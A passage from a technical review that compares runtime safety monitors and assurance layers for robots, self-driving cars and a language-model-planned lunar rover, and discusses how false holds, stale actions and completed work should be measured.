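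Quicker renewal therefore looks like the better choice wherever it is possible. It has drawbacks, such as extra computing and network traffic, and some evidence can't be renewed quickly. In that case, the layer can cut false holds by ignoring changes that don't affect the action, as the factory cell does with its narrower version numbers.

### A sensitivity sweep that leaves out the cost

In some published results, a stricter monitor appears to have no drawback. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a monitor on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. They introduced six kinds of violation equally often, including excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone and a person coming too close. They varied the monitor's sensitivity from 0 to 1, with 1,000 trials per setting.

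| Sensitivity | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 47.8% | 90.5% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 0% | 92.0% |

Unsafe continuation means that the robot carried on despite a violation, so the fall from 79.6% to 0% is an improvement, not a loss of completed work. Detection and unsafe continuation both improve as sensitivity rises, although Qin and colleagues describe a trade-off between them. By these measures, the best setting is always 1. The reason to choose a lower setting is to avoid false alarms, but Qin and colleagues counted neither false alarms nor completed tasks in the sweep, so their results can't show how much completed work, if any, is lost to the extra sensitivity.

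The detection and continuation figures also contain almost the same information, since they add up to 79.6% at every setting up to 0.6 and to 96.4% at 0.8 and 1. The difference of 16.8 percentage points matches the share of violations that involve a person coming too close, about one sixth. The monitor ignores these violations unless its sensitivity exceeds 0.7. At the lower settings, they apparently count neither as detected nor as unsafe continuation, which would make those settings look safer than they are.

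### More interventions, no more completed missions

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) reports both interventions and completed work. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty commands that would not necessarily cause a crash but could ruin its mission, for instance by making it skip a required checkpoint or use up its fuel budget. They tested each monitor in 108 such runs.

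| Monitor | Average number of fallbacks per run | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Checks the mission rules in the present state | 30 | 44% |
| Simplex design for driving safety | 1.4 | 44% |
| Collision-avoidance method | 50 | 40% |
| Predicts driving safety and whether the mission can still succeed | 5.4 | 73% |

The monitor that checked only the present state detected 41% of the faults and intervened often, but usually after the mission was in serious trouble. The predictive monitor used the fallback about a sixth as often and completed far more missions. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of lost work, since a few early interventions can save a mission that many late ones would not. However, every run contained a fault, so the results don't show how much the predictive monitor would interfere with a car whose commands were all correct.

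### Checking only what can't be undone

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much work is lost to caution. It simulates a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model plans the work, and an assurance layer decides which steps the rover may carry out.

The layer treats actions differently depending on whether the rover can undo them. It allows a reversible action unless it has found that one of the action's conditions is false. If the rover drives to a shelf and finds it empty, it loses only time. The layer blocks an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a live power unit, until it has verified every condition. If any are unknown, it searches for the set of measurements that would settle them in time using the fewest resources.

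When no such set exists, the rover enters what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. The layer identifies the blocked action and can prove that no policy relying only on verified knowledge could carry it out during the rest of the mission. Ordinary preset procedures stop because their designers did not foresee the situation, which is a weaker reason.

The study tested two systems of preset procedures on seven missions with unforeseen faults. Both stopped and asked Earth for a new procedure every time, so neither completed a mission. The language model with the new layer completed 20 of 21 runs on the same missions. This comparison somewhat understates what preset procedures can do, because each run ended when the system asked for help, and a real ground team could have replied. After engineers studied the faults and revised the procedures, the systems retried six of the missions. One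 completed four and the other completed all six. The revisions took 39 minutes of work for one of the systems and 224 minutes for the other.

The preset procedures did better on work that their authors had foreseen.

| Median time for successful runs | Language model with the new layer | Preset procedures, two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Routine repairs | 263 s | 251 s and 230 s |
| Routine deliveries | 1,201 s | 464 s and 471 s |

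These times exclude the model's reasoning because the mission clock stopped during it. Reasoning took a median of 744 seconds per run, so the real gap would be wider. A mixed design might follow a preset procedure and call on the language model only when the procedure would stop.

Huang and colleagues also gave the same language model two simpler rules. One rule verifies the conditions of every action, and the other allows any action whose conditions are not known to be false. They compared 27 runs under each rule on the missions that went beyond routine work.

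| What the layer verifies | Runs completed, of 27 | Median time, relative to the fastest run on the same mission |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 25 | 1.50 |
| Irreversible actions only | 25 | 1.10 |
| Nothing in advance | 24 | 1.13 |

Verifying everything slowed the work without completing more of it. The rule that verified nothing in advance saved little by this measure and was dangerous. In its 36 runs, the rover took eight irreversible actions whose conditions were false. In six of them, it tried to deliver cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up. On that mission, the rover completed two of nine runs under this rule and five of seven with the layer that checked irreversible actions. Most of that layer's checks before a delivery took only 5.7 seconds, so here a short hold increased completed work.

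The slowdown came mostly from the extra movements around the measurements. Over the 27 runs, the measurements that verified the conditions of reversible actions took only 69 seconds in total. In one delivery, the rover had already picked up its cargo when it needed to read a serial number plate, which it could read only with an empty gripper. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. The planner could have avoided nearly all of that delay by having the rover read the plate first. Renewing evidence more quickly may therefore depend more on the order of the work than on a faster sensor.

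The system treats permission from Earth like any other condition, one that takes time to obtain and has a latest time to ask. An answer takes about 309 seconds. In most of the missions, Earth drops below the horizon 925 seconds after the start, so the rover has to ask within the first 616. In one run the model first proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, and the layer entered a certified hold almost immediately. Earth would not rise again for 13.4 days. If the model had proposed the request two minutes earlier, the hold could have lasted only five minutes.

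### Safety regions for the road ahead

An assurance layer can also avoid false holds by considering only the conditions the machine will meet. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, applies this to a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The safe region, from which the fallback can still bring the robot back, depends on how sharply the path bends.

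Suppose the fallback can recover from anywhere between 0.4 m left and 0.7 m right of the path on left-hand bends, and between 0.7 m left and 0.4 m right on right-hand bends. A single region that works everywhere can extend only 0.4 m to each side. If the layer knows that only left-hand bends lie ahead, it can let the robot drift 0.7 m to the right. In general, the region has to satisfy

safe region = intersection of the regions for all bends that may come up during recovery.

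The region for the current context is at least as large as the global one because it is an intersection over only some of the bends. The slow part of the calculation, done at design time, took about 100 minutes per fallback. On the robot, each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

In three runs with a learned controller on a real robot, the layer intervened three times, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from its path. That count excludes interventions at the start and end of the track, which had other causes. This is a good result for this controller. A larger region should mean fewer interventions, but Jäger and colleagues didn't run the same controller with a global region, so the result doesn't show how many interventions the method avoided.

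The real robot also needed a wider margin than the theory suggested. In an idealised simulation, predicting one control step ahead kept the robot within its limit. When the researchers introduced faults on the real robot, it broke the limit in every configuration with a one-step prediction, and only a 15-step prediction kept it within the limit in all of them. A longer prediction makes the layer intervene earlier, so the robot loses some of the room that the larger region provides.

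The layer estimates the bend ahead by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path, and this evidence can also be wrong. Fitting over a long stretch can miss a sharp bend and make the region too large, while fitting over a short one is sensitive to noise and causes needless interventions. Choosing the length of the stretch therefore involves the same tradeoff between stale actions and false holds.

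### Figures that belong together

A fair evaluation should report stale actions, false holds, the length of holds, completed work and harm during holds. A design can do well on any one of these measures by doing worse on others. For example, a gate that refuses every action never releases a stale one, but it also blocks all work. None of the studies behind the nine cases reports all five measures.

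D'Agati and colleagues define the stale-release rate as the share of outdated commands that get through, and the false-revocation rate as the share of valid commands that the gate refuses. Before each experiment, they decide which commands will be outdated, so the gate's verdicts can't influence its score. They separately count commands whose conditions lapsed and then recovered, because whether to release those is a policy choice.

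Shraga and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of expired approvals together with how often the fallback takes over and how much useful work gets done. Their reward comparison, described in the section on approvals, measured useful work.

Test results also depend on the share of actions that are stale. Suppose a gate catches 95% of stale actions and wrongly holds 1% of valid ones. In a test where half the actions are stale, it makes 95 correct holds for every false one. If only one action in 1,000 is stale in normal use, then 100,000 actions lead to 95 correct holds and 999 false ones. With 10 seconds per action and 30 per hold, holds take up about 3% of the total time, and more than nine tenths of that goes to false holds. An evaluation therefore needs long runs in which nothing goes wrong, as well as runs with deliberate faults.

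An average does not fully describe how long holds last. Nine holds of 5 seconds and one of 255 seconds have the same average as ten holds of 30 seconds, and lose the same amount of working time. On a road, however, the 255-second hold could block an ambulance, so the longest hold and the share of holds above some harmful length are more useful measures there.

Harm during holds is the easiest figure to leave out, because a safety test may not count what happens once the machine is in its fallback. Iqbal's targets, for example, excluded contacts with the stopped robot. Measuring this harm properly also requires a comparison, since some of it would have happened without the hold. The comparison is hard for a robotaxi fleet, because nobody can repeat a power cut with the cars removed. But a company could simulate the same traffic with cars that wait, cars that pull over and cars that keep driving,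 and compare the delays to everyone else on the road.
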